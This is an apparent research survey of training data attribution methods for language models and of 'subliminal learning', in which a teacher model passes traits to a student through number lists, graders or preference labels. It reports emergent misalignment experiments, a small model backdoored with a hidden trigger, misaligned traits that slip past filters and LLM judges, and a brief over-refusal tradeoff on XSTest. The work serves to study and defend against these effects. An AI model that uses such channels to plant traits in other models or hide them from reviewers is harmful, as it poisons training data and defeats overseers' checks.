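*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through the entire training run, which removes the need to approximate the Hessian. Training is a long calculation whose inputs include the weight of each example, normally 1. MAGIC works backwards from the final behaviour through every update to find how the behaviour responds to a change in each weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) defines this list of responses as the *metagradient*. Storing every intermediate state of a large model would take too much space, so the software saves some and recomputes the rest. The total computation is comparable to that of training. One metagradient can be used to estimate the effect of removing any subset of the data, but each new behaviour requires a new backward pass.

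MAGIC computes the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to a training example's weight, but it still uses a straight line to predict the effect of removing that example. For a model trained to fit the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, it would predict that removing the 10 lowers the mean by 1.5, when the mean actually falls by 2, from 4 to 2.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first public implementations of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. TrackStar uses projected gradients and scales to pre-training data. The paper recommends using the method closest to full differentiation that the user's resources allow. In its test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. But MAGIC and SOURCE need intermediate states from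 training, so outsiders who have only the final weights of a model like Llama can use them on their own fine-tuning of it, but not on its pre-training. For many questions about the same model, EK-FAC and TrackStar are often more practical, because the software can store the training gradients once and reuse them.

Another option is to train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, and trace the behaviour through those weights alone. Quirke and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, mostly biology text related to biosecurity. They used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on the model's answers to biosecurity questions. A developer could use such scores to remove a dangerous passage and keep the rest of the document.

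The older families have also become faster. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran K-FAC and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four GPUs. A layer's gradient is the product of two smaller tables, one of incoming activations and one of gradients at the output, and the software can compare two examples without multiplying these tables out. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a text of 512 tokens, the two tables hold 4.2 million numbers, while the full gradient holds 16.8 million. The software uses whichever route needs less computation. The library also includes AdamW-influence, a 2026 method that follows the training run and accounts for AdamW, a common weight-update rule that keeps running averages of past gradients.

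Researchers are still changing basic parts of these formulas. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the gradient of the standard loss contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Once a model has learned a fact well, *p* is close to 1, so the tokens it learned the fact from have almost no gradient. They used a loss whose gradient lacks this factor and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which made it much easier to find the sources of invented facts.

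### Tracing a concept instead of an output

Each of these methods needs a formula that measures the behaviour, usually the probability of one or more test responses. This works for a fixed phrase like Tulu 3's. It works less well for flattery or malice, which a model can express in many ways, because the scores then depend heavily on the wording of the responses the researcher picked. One remedy, available in Bergson, is to generate several responses to a prompt, have a language model grade how strongly each shows the behaviour, and trace the grades back to the training data.

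Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the response with a direction inside the model. The direction *v* can come from a probe or an SAE feature. If $a_\ell(x)$ is the model's activation at layer *ℓ* on input *x*, they define the behaviour as

$$f_v(x)=v\cdot a_\ell(x)$$

and put this into the influence formula, with EK-FAC for the Hessian. The method still needs some test inputs to run through the model. However, it now estimates how each training example affects the strength of the concept on those inputs, rather than the probability of particular words.

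In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by encouraging the user to buy and use a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training examples by SAE feature. Ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", gave high scores to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality, and most of these groups' influence came from examples the researchers knew to be harmful.

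That direction was a *persona vector*. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, as directions that separate a model's activations when it shows a character trait from its activations when it doesn't. They also proposed a much cheaper way to screen data. For a training prompt *x* with the answer *y*, let *y′* be the answer the model would already give. The *projection difference* is

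$$v\cdot\bigl[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\bigr]$$

A high score means the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer. Suppose the training answer scores 5 on sycophancy. If the model's own answer scores 4.5, training on the example would change the model little, but if it scores 1, training could change the model considerably. An even simpler version, the *vector filter*, skips the model's own answer and uses $v\cdot a(x,y)$, so it would give the example a 5 in both cases.

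Kowal and colleagues show that projection is a simplified form of Concept Influence. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats every weight as equally easy to move. They do the same with the matrix that links a change in the weights on one input to a change in the activations on another. They also replace the gradient of the loss with the difference between the two activations. The resulting score measures how much an example resembles the trait, and no longer estimates the effect of removing the example. This resemblance is often, but not always, a good guide to what the model will learn from the example.

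The two approaches differ greatly in cost:

| Method | What it scores | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the probability of test responses | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the strength of the concept | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | Trait in the training answer, minus trait in the model's own | 142 |
| Vector filter | Trait in the training answer | 57 |

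At these speeds, a million examples would take the vector filter about 16 hours and Concept Influence about two weeks. These figures leave out the time needed to estimate the inverse Hessian, so the true gap is larger. Concept Influence saves no time compared with ordinary influence functions, so its advantage over them has to come from better scores.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer becomes harmful more generally. They used four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school maths problems. Half the examples in each were harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, and trained again. A language model graded how "evil" the results were, from 0 to 100.

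Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. Projection also beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the harmful training answers resemble the harmful behaviour in the test. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. Wrong sums don't resemble evil behaviour, even if training on enough of them makes a model behave badly, so Concept Influence's extra computation is most valuable for this kind of data. The ranking also varied with the trait. For sycophancy in the same model, projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice.

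The vector filter did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of it raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest also gave 67, with an evil score of 0.8. All these evil scores are near the bottom of a 100-point scale, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on a more harmful dataset. But someone cleaning up an ordinary set of conversations has little reason to start with the method that takes twenty times as much compute.

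Projection can also screen data before fine-tuning. This works only if the direction keeps its meaning as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors form early in pre-training, and that vectors taken from early checkpoints can still push the finished assistant towards the same trait.

Both approaches need a direction to start from, so an investigator has to know roughly what to look for. Kowal and colleagues tried to relax this requirement on a tiny model with 33 million parameters, which they had trained to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They trained SAE-like dictionaries on the model before and after this training and selected the new features. Concept Influence with these features ranked the examples containing the trigger near the top, without using any information about what the trigger was.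 Larger models change in many more ways during fine-tuning, so the relevant features may be much harder to pick out.

### Working backwards from the output

If *f* is the loss on some output, swapping that output and the training example doesn't change the result of the influence formula. A researcher can therefore train the model a little on the output and see which training examples it now predicts better or worse.

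Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this in both directions. They make two copies of the model and take ten small steps with each, so that one copy becomes more likely to produce the output and the other less likely. A rough estimate of the curvature, with one number per weight, limits changes to the weights that matter most for the rest of the data. The score of a training example *x* is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies:

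$$\bigl|\,\ell(x,\theta_-)-\ell(x,\theta_+)\,\bigr|$$

Once the copies exist, scoring an example only requires running it through each of them, without computing or storing gradients. The score is an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether the example made the output more or less likely.

Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on two small models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on books from Project Gutenberg. They took the ten highest-scoring examples for each output, trained the original model on them for one step, and measured how much the probability of the output changed. On Wikipedia the average change was 78%, against 57% for examples from a keyword search and 9% for a simplified version of TrackStar. The change was 59% when they used only the copy that had become less likely to produce the output, so the second copy adds information. Keyword search did better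 when they used only the top example, probably because sentences about the same fact tend to share words. They also retrained the Gutenberg model without the top examples, and the loss on the outputs rose more than with the other methods, but they tested only four outputs this way.

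## How reliable is attribution to training examples?

An attribution method gives every training example a score, even if the scores are useless. Reading the top-ranked examples is a poor check, because an example can look relevant to a behaviour and have no effect on it. Researchers therefore test whether the scores predict the outputs of models retrained on other data, whether the top-ranked examples include the documents that taught the behaviour, and whether changing the top-ranked examples changes the behaviour. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another.

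### Predicting the outputs of retrained models

Park and colleagues, who developed TRAK, also proposed what is now the standard prediction test, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). A researcher draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, all the same size, trains a model on each, and records its output $f(S_j)$. The attribution method predicts that output by adding up the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the outputs and the predictions:

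$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Bigl(\bigl\{f(S_j)\bigr\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Bigl\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Bigr\}_{j=1}^{m}\Bigr)$$

It is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order, and around 0 if they do no better than chance.

Take the model that fits the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Influence functions estimate that these numbers contribute −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 1.5 to the mean. There are six ways to train on two of the four:

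| Training subset | Sum of scores | Mean after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | −1.25 | 1.5 |
| 1, 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 2, 3 | −0.75 | 2.5 |
| 1, 10 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| 2, 10 | 1 | 6 |
| 3, 10 | 1.25 | 6.5 |

Both columns rise from top to bottom, so the LDS is 1, even though the predictions span only 2.5 and the true means span 5. The LDS doesn't measure the size of the effects. Errors on less important examples also lower it less. A method that swapped the scores of 1 and 3 would still get 0.54, because it would correctly predict that subsets with the 10 have higher means.

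Training noise lowers the LDS. Two models trained on the same subset give different outputs, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out the size of the effect. Let *ρ* be the correlation without noise, *R* the number of training runs averaged for each subset, and *λ* the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of data. Then

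$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

This holds for ordinary correlation, and rank correlation shrinks similarly. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, *λ* was typically 3.43, so with five runs per subset even a perfect method would score only about 0.77. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, *λ* was 0.39 and a perfect method would score 0.96. Someone comparing the two scores might wrongly conclude that the method works better on language. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from two runs per subset and correct for it. Their correction matched the accuracy of the usual five-run procedure with 2 to 5 times fewer training runs.

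A method with a high LDS may still fail to predict the effects of some deletions. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the test uses only sums of individual scores, so it can't distinguish two models of the data that agree on those scores but differ on how examples combine. Random subsets are also a fairly mild test. According to *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), removing random examples from a large dataset should change the weights little, so the error in influence estimates should be small. If the model learned a phrase from a thousand near-identical examples, a random half of the data would still contain about 500 of them.

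*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more precise test of methods that follow the training run. The researchers left one example out of a single update, repeated the rest of the run exactly, and compared the actual change in the loss with the predicted change. The largest avoidable error came from formulas that assume plain gradient descent, but nearly all modern models are trained with AdamW. For GPT-2, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate (which sets the size of each update) they tried. For Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

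Most of the remaining error came from approximating each update as linear. This approximation is worse for larger updates, and the errors accumulate over the rest of training. Scores are therefore most reliable for examples the model sees late in training, at a low learning rate. This makes them better suited to fine-tuning than to early pre-training, though Deng and colleagues tested no model larger than Llama 3.2 1B.

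### Duplicate examples

Suppose two websites publish the same paragraph, and a model answers a question about it correctly 90% of the time if at least one copy is in its training data, and 10% of the time if neither is. Deleting one copy doesn't change this rate, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Deleting both lowers the rate by 80 points. The Shapley value of each copy is 40 points, the average of the 80 it adds if it is added first and the 0 it adds if it is added second. A method that follows training may also give both copies high scores, because the model was learning from both. But removing only one of them would still leave the model's success rate unchanged.

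Redundancy also distorts the scores of groups. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* reports tests on 1,700 groups of training examples per dataset, many of them chosen for their similar members. The sum of the individual influences usually underestimated the effect of removing the group. When data is added instead, the sum tends to overestimate the effect. Two near-duplicates may each look valuable, but the second adds little once the model has trained on the first.

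Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for part of this. Let $e_i$ be the usual estimate of the effect of removing example *i* alone, $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ the direction in which that example moves the weights, and $H_f$ the matrix of second derivatives of the behaviour *f*. They estimate the effect of removing a group *S* as

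$$\sum_{i\in S}e_i+\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}u_i^{\top}H_f\,u_j$$

The first term is the usual sum of influences. Duplicating an example doubles this term and quadruples the second, so the estimate no longer treats the two copies as independent. On six combinations of dataset and model, the formula predicted the results of retraining better than the sum alone. It also beat earlier methods on five of seven tasks when Heo and colleagues used it to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. In that setting, picking the examples with the highest individual influence did worse than picking at random. High-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so the selected set can be repetitive.

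### Finding the documents that taught a fact

Yu and colleagues tested retrieval with invented facts so that they would know the source of each one. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returned the same value, and measured what share of a fact's *N* documents appeared among the *N* top-ranked ones. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. The researchers then added distractors, which were documents that copied the format of the test question but described an unrelated function. The distractors brought TRAK's share close to zero and also lowered EK-FAC's.

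BM25, a standard keyword search, did well throughout because each function had a unique name. The other methods therefore missed evidence that was in the text. At least some of these failures can be fixed. A document's score normally averages over all its tokens, which dilutes the signal from the few that state the fact. Using a different loss and only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of relevant documents found by a simple comparison of gradients from 0.01 to 1.00, in a setting with 50 documents per fact plus distractors. The new loss also helped TRAK on a benchmark of real facts, where deleting its top-ranked documents and retraining lowered accuracy by 40% instead of 8%.

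Pre-training is harder to control, because a model can learn a fact or a grammatical rule from many places. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair saw the whole dataset, and the other saw it without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or the two names in a fact. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked how many of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property.

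Influence methods scored at most 86% on phrases like "there are few cars", 51% on two other constructions, 30% on reflexives such as "himself", and 35% on facts. Keyword search scored 100% on the reflexives but did worse than the best influence method on facts.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the question. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, is partial evidence for "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 19% of the top-ranked sentences contained both names, such as Paris and France, and 66% contained only one. Some of these may have affected the answer, since a model trained on many mentions of "France" may be more likely to guess it. Others probably ranked highly because of how the method works. About a fifth were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to a scaling step that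 gives a name more weight in a short text.

These figures may also overstate how well the methods work. The researchers ranked sentences by how much more each influenced the right answer than a wrong one, but an investigator may not have a matched wrong answer. Ranking by influence on the right answer alone wasn't enough for two of the four constructions.

### What the scores measure

Defenders of influence functions reply that retrieval tests measure the wrong thing. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) distinguishes documents that state a fact from documents that change the model's prediction. Training the model a little more on the documents ranked highest by TrackStar, the paper's attribution method, raised the probability of the right answer much more than training it on documents that stated the fact. A method can therefore fail a retrieval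 test because it ranks more influential documents above those that state the fact. As models improve, more of the influential documents also state the fact.

There is a similar reply to the complaint that influence functions predict retraining badly. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the version people use for neural networks, with the small constant *λ* added to the curvature, solves a different problem. (This *λ* is unrelated to the noise ratio in the LDS.) The problem starts from the finished weights $\theta^s$ and looks for

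$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D\bigl(\hat y_i(\theta),\hat y_i(\theta^s)\bigr)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs $\hat y_i$ on the training data, as measured by *D*. The middle term makes example *z* count slightly more or less. The last term penalises changes to the weights. The influence formula gives the exact answer for a linear approximation of the network.

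That answer could help an engineer find a mislabelled image behind an error. A data owner who wants to know how the model would have turned out without their work needs a different answer, because a model trained from scratch might learn the same thing from the remaining data.

### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting examples

In an intervention test, researchers change the training examples that an attribution method ranks highest, retrain the model, and compare the effect with that of making the same change to random examples. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes one version, the *brittleness test*, in which researchers count how many top-ranked examples they have to remove to flip a prediction.

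In a July 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee describe trying to reduce seven chatbot habits by removing the training data linked to them. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples, ranked the examples with EK-FAC, probes, other activation-based scores and a language-model judge, then removed the top 10% or 25%. For every habit except refusing harmful requests, removing these examples generally worked no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top 10% didn't make the model say it any less.

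The methods did better when the researchers had planted a bad source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, which produced emergent misalignment, and removed 6,000 examples in each trial:

| How they chose the examples | Share from the bad source | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
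| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method but reduced the behaviour much less, so retrieval accuracy didn't predict the effect of the intervention.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the OLMo model already had most of the seven habits before fine-tuning, as part of an assistant persona that almost any chat data would bring out. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced most of the habits, but not refusal. Their evidence on bold text is less secure. They removed bold formatting from training documents and saw no change, but a commenter on their post found in a quick replication that removing it from the right data helped.

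Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether the problem lies in the choice of examples or in what researchers do to them. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that should most strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote the responses while keeping the prompts. Deleting and doubling had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses shifted the tendency in the intended direction, and by much more than rewriting random examples did.

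The same pattern held for refusing harmful requests. On the HarmBench safety test, OLMo2-7B scored 0.84 after normal training. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal gave 0.83, and deleting random ones gave 0.81. Rewriting the supposedly supportive examples to comply with requests lowered the score to 0.42, while doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.63. Rewriting the supposedly supportive examples as refusals raised the score to 0.86, but the score on XSTest, which penalises refusing harmless requests, fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

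Rewriting responses adds new information to the training data, so it can't show that the original responses caused the model to refuse. It does show that influence scores can find examples that are useful to rewrite, even when deleting them has no effect.

### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods may give different answers. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, with 1,000 training documents for each model. The methods came from families that used gradients, the model's activations, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. The full document rankings agreed little across families, and within families only the two embedding methods agreed well.

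The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it passed 65% only between word-based and embedding methods. A substitute that needs less compute should therefore come from the same family as the method it replaces, although agreement within a family may only reflect shared assumptions. Results also depend on a method's settings. Tong and colleagues show that TRAK can miss influential examples if it compresses the gradients too much.

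### Debugging, curation and credit

The evidence supports using attribution for debugging, if investigators treat the top-ranked examples as leads. These examples are often related to the behaviour even when they lack the expected property, and a person can read a few dozen of them. It makes sense to run a keyword search as well, then delete or rewrite the suspected examples and retrain.

The case for using attribution to curate data is strongest when a distinct bad source causes the problem, as with the financial advice. A developer should check that removing the examples it identifies works better than removing random ones, and that a language-model judge or a probe wouldn't do better. Filtering has worked much less well against general chatbot habits. Attribution can also help to choose new data if the method accounts for overlap between examples. Deng and colleagues got good results by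 scoring examples during training and looking only a few steps ahead, which limits the accumulated error.

The evidence doesn't support using these scores to pay data owners or assign legal blame. In the example of the two websites, each would get no credit under leave-one-out scores but 40 points under Shapley values. If a third website copied the paragraph, each site's Shapley value would fall to about 27 points, although the model would behave the same. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of unfair compensation and unwarranted blame. Schoenegger and Roth note that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

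## What happens when one model writes another's training data?

Training data attribution traces a model's behavior to its training examples, but other models now write many of those examples. A developer may have one model write responses, a second discard the bad ones and a third grade the rest, before the final model trains on the result. Tulu 3's phrase "I hope it is correct" came from such a pipeline, and researchers could find it by reading the data. But a model can also pass on a trait to another model through text that shows no sign of it.

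### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. It appeared in the journal Nature in April 2026, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The basic experiment, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated on open models, has four steps:

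1. The researchers give a model, the *teacher*, a trait. They usually do this with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), such as "You love cats."
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. Nief and colleagues kept 10,000 replies.
4. The researchers fine-tune a *student*, a fresh copy of the original model, on these replies without the teacher's system prompt. Then they ask it to name its favourite animal.

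In the original study, student models named owls over 60% of the time after training on data from a teacher model that preferred owls, compared with about 12% without this training, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

Cloud and colleagues checked whether a reader could find a clue to the trait in the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that language models acting as judges could not identify the trait from the data. Neither could a model with hundreds or thousands of the examples in its prompt, so the student has to train on the numbers to acquire the trait. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the signal. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden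 habits from each other* reports that the effect disappeared when the student was instead a model based on Qwen2.5 trained on the same data, and that even closely related models from different checkpoints did not always pick up the trait.

### Why the starting model matters

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose teacher and student both start with the weights $\theta_0$, and fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount *Δ*. Let *f(x, θ)* be one of the model's outputs on an input *x*, and let *g* be the gradient of that output at $\theta_0$. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *g·Δ*. If the student trains to reduce half the square of this gap, one step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* changes its weights by

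$$\delta=\eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)\,g$$

The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

$$\delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)^2\ \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step can't point away from the teacher.

If a model has two weights, with *g* = (1, 2) and *Δ* = (3, −1), the overlap between *g* and *Δ* is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student moves by (0.1, 0.2), and the overlap of that step with the teacher's change is 0.1 × 1² = 0.1. The student's second weight increases even though the teacher's decreased, but the student still ends up slightly closer to the teacher (3.14 away instead of 3.16). If *g* were (1, 3), the overlap would be zero and the student wouldn't move.

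This argument holds whatever *x* is about. If the teacher acquired its trait by taking one small step that lowered some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss, or leaves it unchanged, even when *x* is a list of numbers. This is no longer guaranteed if the student starts from different weights. If the student's gradient is (1, 4) and the gap between the outputs is still 1, its step is (0.1, 0.4). The overlap of that step with (3, −1) is −0.1, so the student moves away from the teacher.

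The effect is easiest to see in a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has some extra outputs. The teacher learns from labelled digits, and its training ignores the extra outputs. A student with the same starting weights then learns to copy only those outputs, on images of random noise. It classifies digits well above chance, although it never trained on any. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) measures the angle between the student's first step and the change that training made to the teacher. This measurement, taken before the student was trained, had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with how well the trait later transferred. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to many steps and finds that more extra outputs improve the transfer, because each one can convey another part of the teacher's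 change.

The calculation fits language models less well. A teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so *Δ* is zero and the argument doesn't strictly apply. The calculation also assumes plain gradient descent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) found that plain gradient descent did not transfer the trait between language models, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates. The trait transferred only with an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, so the guarantee no longer holds.

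### Which tokens carry the trait?

Teachers with different favourite animals choose the same next token at most positions. Schrodi and colleagues showed that a teacher's trait transfers mainly through the few *divergence tokens*, where the teachers' choices differ. Training on these tokens alone preserved the transfer, and leaving them out weakened it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares how likely each token is under a trait prompt and under neutral prompts. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67% of the total difference in a sequence from an owl-loving teacher, and 71% in a sequence from a malicious teacher.

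These tokens may have no meaningful link to the trait. If there were such a link, for example if a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats have nine lives, random noise in the model's weights should weaken the signal. Hadley and Gultepe added noise to both teacher and student, and transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama. They conclude that accidental connections inside the model play a key role, though they tried only one version of the test.

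Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector. When they removed this vector's direction from the teacher's activations as it wrote its numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. They also applied the vectors for 16 animals directly to the original model. A preference for an animal tended to transfer to students when that animal's vector strongly changed the original model's preferences, and it never transferred for the four animals whose vectors had no effect.

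Hadley and Gultepe partly disagree. Their students imitated a steering vector when the teacher had been steered with one, but not when the teacher had been given a system prompt instead. The two teams used different models and measured their vectors differently, which may explain some of the conflict. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a steering vector directly on the numbers from prompted teachers, and that vector also failed to transfer the preference.

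### When transfer fails

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with adapters of different *ranks*, a measure of how many independent directions of change an adapter allows. The model named wolves in 9% of answers without training, 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. Training all the weights removed the effect, and so did changing the system prompt. The rank-32 student named wolves in only 13% of answers without a system prompt, compared with 50% under its usual one.

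Data can carry a teacher's trait even when a student trained on them doesn't show it, so finding no trait with one training recipe reveals little about what another recipe would produce. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recovered the teacher's preference even from datasets that had almost no effect on Llama students. Those students did acquire the preference when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the system prompt, or trained only the table that turns tokens into activations. Hadley and Gultepe got preferences of nearly 100% from Llama 3.1 8B with three times as many examples, whereas Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1.

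### Filters and graders

A model can introduce a trait into other models just by selecting their training data. In *logit-linear selection*, a model scores existing preference pairs by how much a given system prompt would strengthen its preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. Hu and colleagues used the small model OLMo-2-1B and a prompt describing extreme sycophancy to pick 25,000 pairs out of 740,000. Training on these pairs made five models more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the model that picked them, even though no single example contains the sycophancy. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, MIT lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), explains that each pair is only weakly related to the target behaviour, but thousands of small effects in the same direction add up.

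Such effects don't always require the teacher and student to share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports transferring favourable views of subjects such as Catholicism and New York City between model families through normal-looking text.

Removing the suspicious parts of a teacher's output may not stop a student from learning them. Madl trained students to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token except the name of one commercial product or company, which was left out of the loss. The students' probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average, because the teacher had also made tokens with output weights similar to the name's more likely.

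A teacher model can pass on a trait even if the student writes all the text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning on a misaligned teacher's responses with *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher only supplies its probability for each token. A language model had removed misaligned responses from the fine-tuning data. Llama 3.1 8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time before training, 57.6% after fine-tuning and 67.2% after on-policy distillation. In a separate test, filtering the student's responses during distillation removed 15–20% of them and made no difference to the final rate of misaligned answers.

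Askin and colleagues then separated the grader from the writer. They misaligned some models on medical tutoring and others on summaries of sports texts. One model wrote the responses, and the student learned to match another model's probabilities on them:

| Grader's misaligned task | Writer's misaligned task | Student's misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 52.8% |
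| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 12.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 16.4% |

Changing the writer had little effect, while changing the grader moved the rate by 35 to 40 percentage points. The prompts affected the strength of the transfer. On-policy distillation gave 67.2% misaligned answers with general requests and 24.5% with maths problems.

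These graders scored every token, but a model can also pass on a trait by choosing between whole responses. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A judge model told to love cats scored each list by comparing how likely it was with and without that instruction. The highest-scoring list was labeled as preferred and the lowest as rejected. Training on these labels raised the student's preference for cats, and swapping the labels lowered it. The rise was 5.5 on the measure used, compared with 6.5 for students trained on text written by the biased model.

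In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a more common training method. The student makes eight attempts at each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. Each score was the probability the judge assigned to the text, whereas many judges in practice write out a rating. Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, judge, animals and type of text, and excluded two because the students' text failed a validity check. They established transfer in 17 of the remaining 46. Removing only the difference between the two judges' scores eliminated the effect, and they detected no transfer with judges from another model family.

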